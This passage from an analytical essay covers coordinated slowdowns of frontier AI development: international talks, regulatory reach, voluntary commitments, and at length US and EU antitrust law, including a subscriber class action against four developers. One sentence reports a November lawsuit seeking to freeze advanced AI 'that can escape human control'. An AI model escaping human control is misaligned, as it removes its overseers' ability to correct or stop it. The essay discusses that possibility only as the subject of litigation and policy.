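They came somewhat closer in September, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping. The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* that the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Amodei welcomed the channel. It is less than an agreement to slow down, but it could be part of one. In Alaga and Schuett's plan for a coordinated pause, developers can stop only after they learn that another developer's model has failed a test. Two governments that already warn each other about incidents could pass that news on.

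Regulators have some power over foreign developers because they can restrict access to their markets. The EU AI Act applies to Chinese and American companies that offer their models in Europe. But a company that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe can leave that market if complying would cost more than it earns there. Europe and the United States would have more influence together than either has alone, though a developer from another country could still refuse to comply if it had enough customers at home.

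Open-weight models are harder to control because a regulator can stop a company from offering one in Europe but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Any duty therefore has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights. The European Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those that pose a systemic risk. Willison notes that Anthropic has denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models but has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A successful crackdown would slow developers that rely on copying, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from publishing a model of their own.

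Restricting chips can affect more developers than restricting market access, because every developer needs chips, including one that sells nothing abroad. American export controls already reduce what Chinese developers can train, so they slow only one side. They don't make a Chinese developer more careful with the chips it has. They also give China a reason to build its own supply, and they need other countries' help to work. The National reports that a new measure Amodei supports has met opposition in the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chip factories need.

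Governments could instead offer chips in return for inspections. Unlike a simple ban, this would give a Chinese developer a reason to join a common standard. But Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking China's cooperation, so his third step needs another incentive. A shared fear of accidents may be the only one available, and it would have to be strong enough to persuade China to accept limits while the United States kept its advantage in chips.

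A well-funded domestic start-up with no product could also avoid California's strictest duties, because it could train a model above the state's computing threshold and still have less than $500 million in revenue. It might be using that model only to improve the next one. The European threshold depends on computing alone, so low revenue doesn't exempt a company from it, but it can miss a model that became capable with little computing by learning from the answers of another company's model.

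### Are voluntary commitments enough?

About 400 scientists signed a letter in October arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. Bill Gates said the same about self-regulation in September, according to Stan. The companies' record supports this view. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and companies are just as free to leave the Accord.

Making the promises binding would not by itself slow development. If Congress enacted the Accord word for word, a company could be taken to court for failing to hire an auditor, but it could still train at full speed. The critics need a law with different requirements as well as stronger penalties. The most concrete proposal so far is Amodei's waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one.

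The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defends voluntary commitments because they are flexible. A company can replace an outdated test within weeks, while a legislature may need years. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature first voted on it. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the leading model's score rises by more than 20 points in that time, about the difference between o3 and GPT-6 Astra. If lawmakers had written a specific test into the bill, it could have become useless before the law took effect.

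The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar view of technical details. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers and hopes to help them develop practices that could later become formal standards. This makes sense for methods that nobody has perfected, such as monitoring large groups of agents.

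But flexibility also lets a company relax a commitment when it becomes expensive, and the duty to pass tests need not be optional just because the tests need updating. The EU's AI Act sets the duties, while a voluntary code of practice, which experts can revise more easily, describes one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

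## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly. They could agree there to train new models more slowly, but their lawyers would probably advise against it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and a promise between rivals to hold back their products could be one.

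### What the Sherman Act forbids

Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves so they can charge more. A court would hold the agreement illegal per se, which means it would condemn the agreement without studying its effects, because agreements like it almost always hurt customers. If the bakeries shared a delivery van instead, the court would apply the rule of reason and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

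Both tests apply only to agreements. As Felstead points out, a developer that pauses alone hasn't made an agreement, and neither has a developer that watches its rivals and slows down when they do. The tacit restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models is therefore lawful, as long as each firm decides for itself.

A public offer to slow down if others do is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would end a price war with its only rival. The rival never accepted, but the FTC relied on a separate law that also covers invitations to collude. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down is vaguer and doesn't concern prices. Naming the rivals and the length of the pause would make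 the offer more credible, but also more like an invitation to collude.

A company that breaks Section 1 can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and its executives up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors normally reserve such charges for obvious cartels. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If a joint slowdown reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month each for six months, customers would lose $120 million and the damages would be $360 million. Anthropic took in about $360 million every two days in the third quarter of 2026. A developer probably has more to fear from criminal charges, years of litigation or an order to stop cooperating than from damages of that size.

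### Research, testing and speed

Joint safety research is the least legally risky way for developers to cooperate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify for these protections, but notes that the law excludes agreements to restrict output. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released models, possibly because they feared regulators.

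Developers can also warn one another about attacks. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats this as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but says that discussing release dates and training investment carries much more legal risk. That risk is a problem for tacit restraint, which works better when rivals know about one another's unreleased models. A developer that publishes such information for everyone, as OpenAI did with its perplexity figures, takes less risk than one that exchanges it privately.

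Common testing standards are somewhat riskier than research because companies can use them to shut out a competitor. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Court ruled that the association's influence on legislators did not protect the steel conduit makers from liability.

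Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason. A 2004 law guarantees this treatment to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals, but not to the companies that take part. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might not qualify if they ran it alone. Courts have also shielded stock exchanges' rules from antitrust claims where the SEC supervised them. The Authority would lack that protection because it would have no such supervision.

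An agreement among competitors on how fast to develop AI carries the most legal risk. Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat one as a limit on output, which is normally illegal per se. The law firm thinks a court would view companies very differently if they invested in safety research together but set their own timetables. The Justice Department sued over an alleged agreement to slow innovation in 1969, when it accused the largest American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

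AI developers could reply that they would still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, and that judges should hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright. A court might accept this and apply the rule of reason, but the developers would find out only after signing.

According to Felstead, Alaga and Schuett's designs for a joint pause carry different legal risks. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and high if developers sign a contract with one another. Using a shared auditor carries a risk between the two, because each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work.

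Courts disagree about other cases in which competitors share an intermediary. In 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had colluded through shared pricing software. In July 2026 another appeals court revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City, partly because each hotel allegedly knew its rivals were giving the software private data, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

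Developers designing a joint pause therefore face a dilemma. Felstead observes that notification, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists.

### Is safety a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so judges could not decide otherwise for one industry.

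This precedent limits what companies can argue even under the rule of reason. They may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. Developers could perhaps defend common tests by arguing that they help buyers compare the safety of models. A pace limit is much harder to defend this way, because its purpose is to relieve competitive pressure.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The second reason is weak, because people who die when a bridge collapses usually didn't hire the engineer either, and the Court still rejected the society's defence. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but a judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that.

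European Union law, at least as written, leaves more room for such arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". But it allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A joint pause by all the leading developers would be hard to justify under the last condition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission accepted that car makers could cooperate on the technology, but not that they could agree to restrict it.

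### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for industry-wide pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Three of the plaintiffs are lawyers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*.

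The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mostly on 12 September. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the supportive posts by Musk, Altman and Hassabis as the acceptance. They also allege coordination since July. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim harm because their subscriptions will be worth less.

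They accept that safety may require slower development. But they reject a deal that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the engineers' case. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption. One of them, Cheyenne Hunt, complains that the companies wrote this deal, enforce it themselves and can rewrite it whenever they like.

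There is also an economic reason to treat the two kinds of restraint differently. If Anthropic slows down alone, a dissatisfied subscriber can switch to ChatGPT, but if all four companies slow down, there may be nothing better to switch to. The claimed harm is still hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' wish for binding rules, because a law that slowed every developer would reduce the value of their subscriptions just as much.

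The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but those promises do not limit the companies' speed. Evidence from private meetings could be much stronger, depending on what the companies discussed.

The AI subscribers also have to prove a loss. In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed, Legal 500 reports. The AI subscribers, who sued four days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, would similarly need to show that better models would have arrived sooner.

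SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute and usually hears each customer's claim separately. The subscribers opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

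The same four companies and Meta also face a lawsuit for not stopping. In November, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). If a judge ordered a freeze, the companies could obey without agreeing with each other to do so.

### Exemption, guidance or law

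In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its safety work. He is probably right about evaluators and shared tests, but that doesn't settle whether developers could also lawfully agree on how fast to proceed.

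The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would keep rivals out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both. A company could honestly want an exemption to cover the years before regulation arrives, but the worry about smaller rivals is harder to dismiss. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share that worry.

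Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But his law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation. So assurances about safety work are little help to developers that want to pause together.

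| Way out | What developers could do together | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Research, test and share warnings, while each sets its own speed | Federal agencies, states and customers |
| Amodei's waiver | Hold certain conversations about safety | States and customers, unless Congress grants the waiver |
| Agency guidance or a review letter | Whatever the agency has described or reviewed | States and customers |
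| Safe harbour passed by Congress | Possibly pause after a model fails a safety test | Depends on the law |
| Pace limit set by law | Slow down as the law requires | Nobody, over obeying it |

Agency guidance would be the easiest option to change as AI develops. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the unnamed experts opposed a formal exemption and many wanted guidance. But neither guidance nor a letter binds courts, states or private plaintiffs, so neither would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

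Only Congress can create a new exemption from federal antitrust law. Felstead proposes amending the joint research law to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited process that others can review. Courts would then not automatically condemn the developers' agreement, but the developers could still lose under the engineers' precedent unless Congress told courts to count safety as a benefit. Congress could instead exempt the conduct entirely, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

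The Defense Production Act might come closer to Amodei's waiver. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Applying it to an AI slowdown would be a much bigger step, and the administration would have to want the slowdown.

If the law required developers to slow down, they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. They can lobby for such a law together, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress to require a waiting period, even though agreeing on one between themselves would be legally risky.

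The White House Accord doesn't change antitrust law or give the companies immunity from it, though four of its six signatories are defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit. Official encouragement doesn't give them immunity either. In 1940 the Supreme Court restored the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval by government employees would not have protected them. The Accord's promises carry little legal risk because they concern practice rather than speed, but the president's signature would not protect a side agreement on speed.

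For now, a developer can stop training on its own for as long as it likes without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. If it first gets its rivals to promise to stop too, it no longer has to fear falling behind them, but all of them risk breaking the law.
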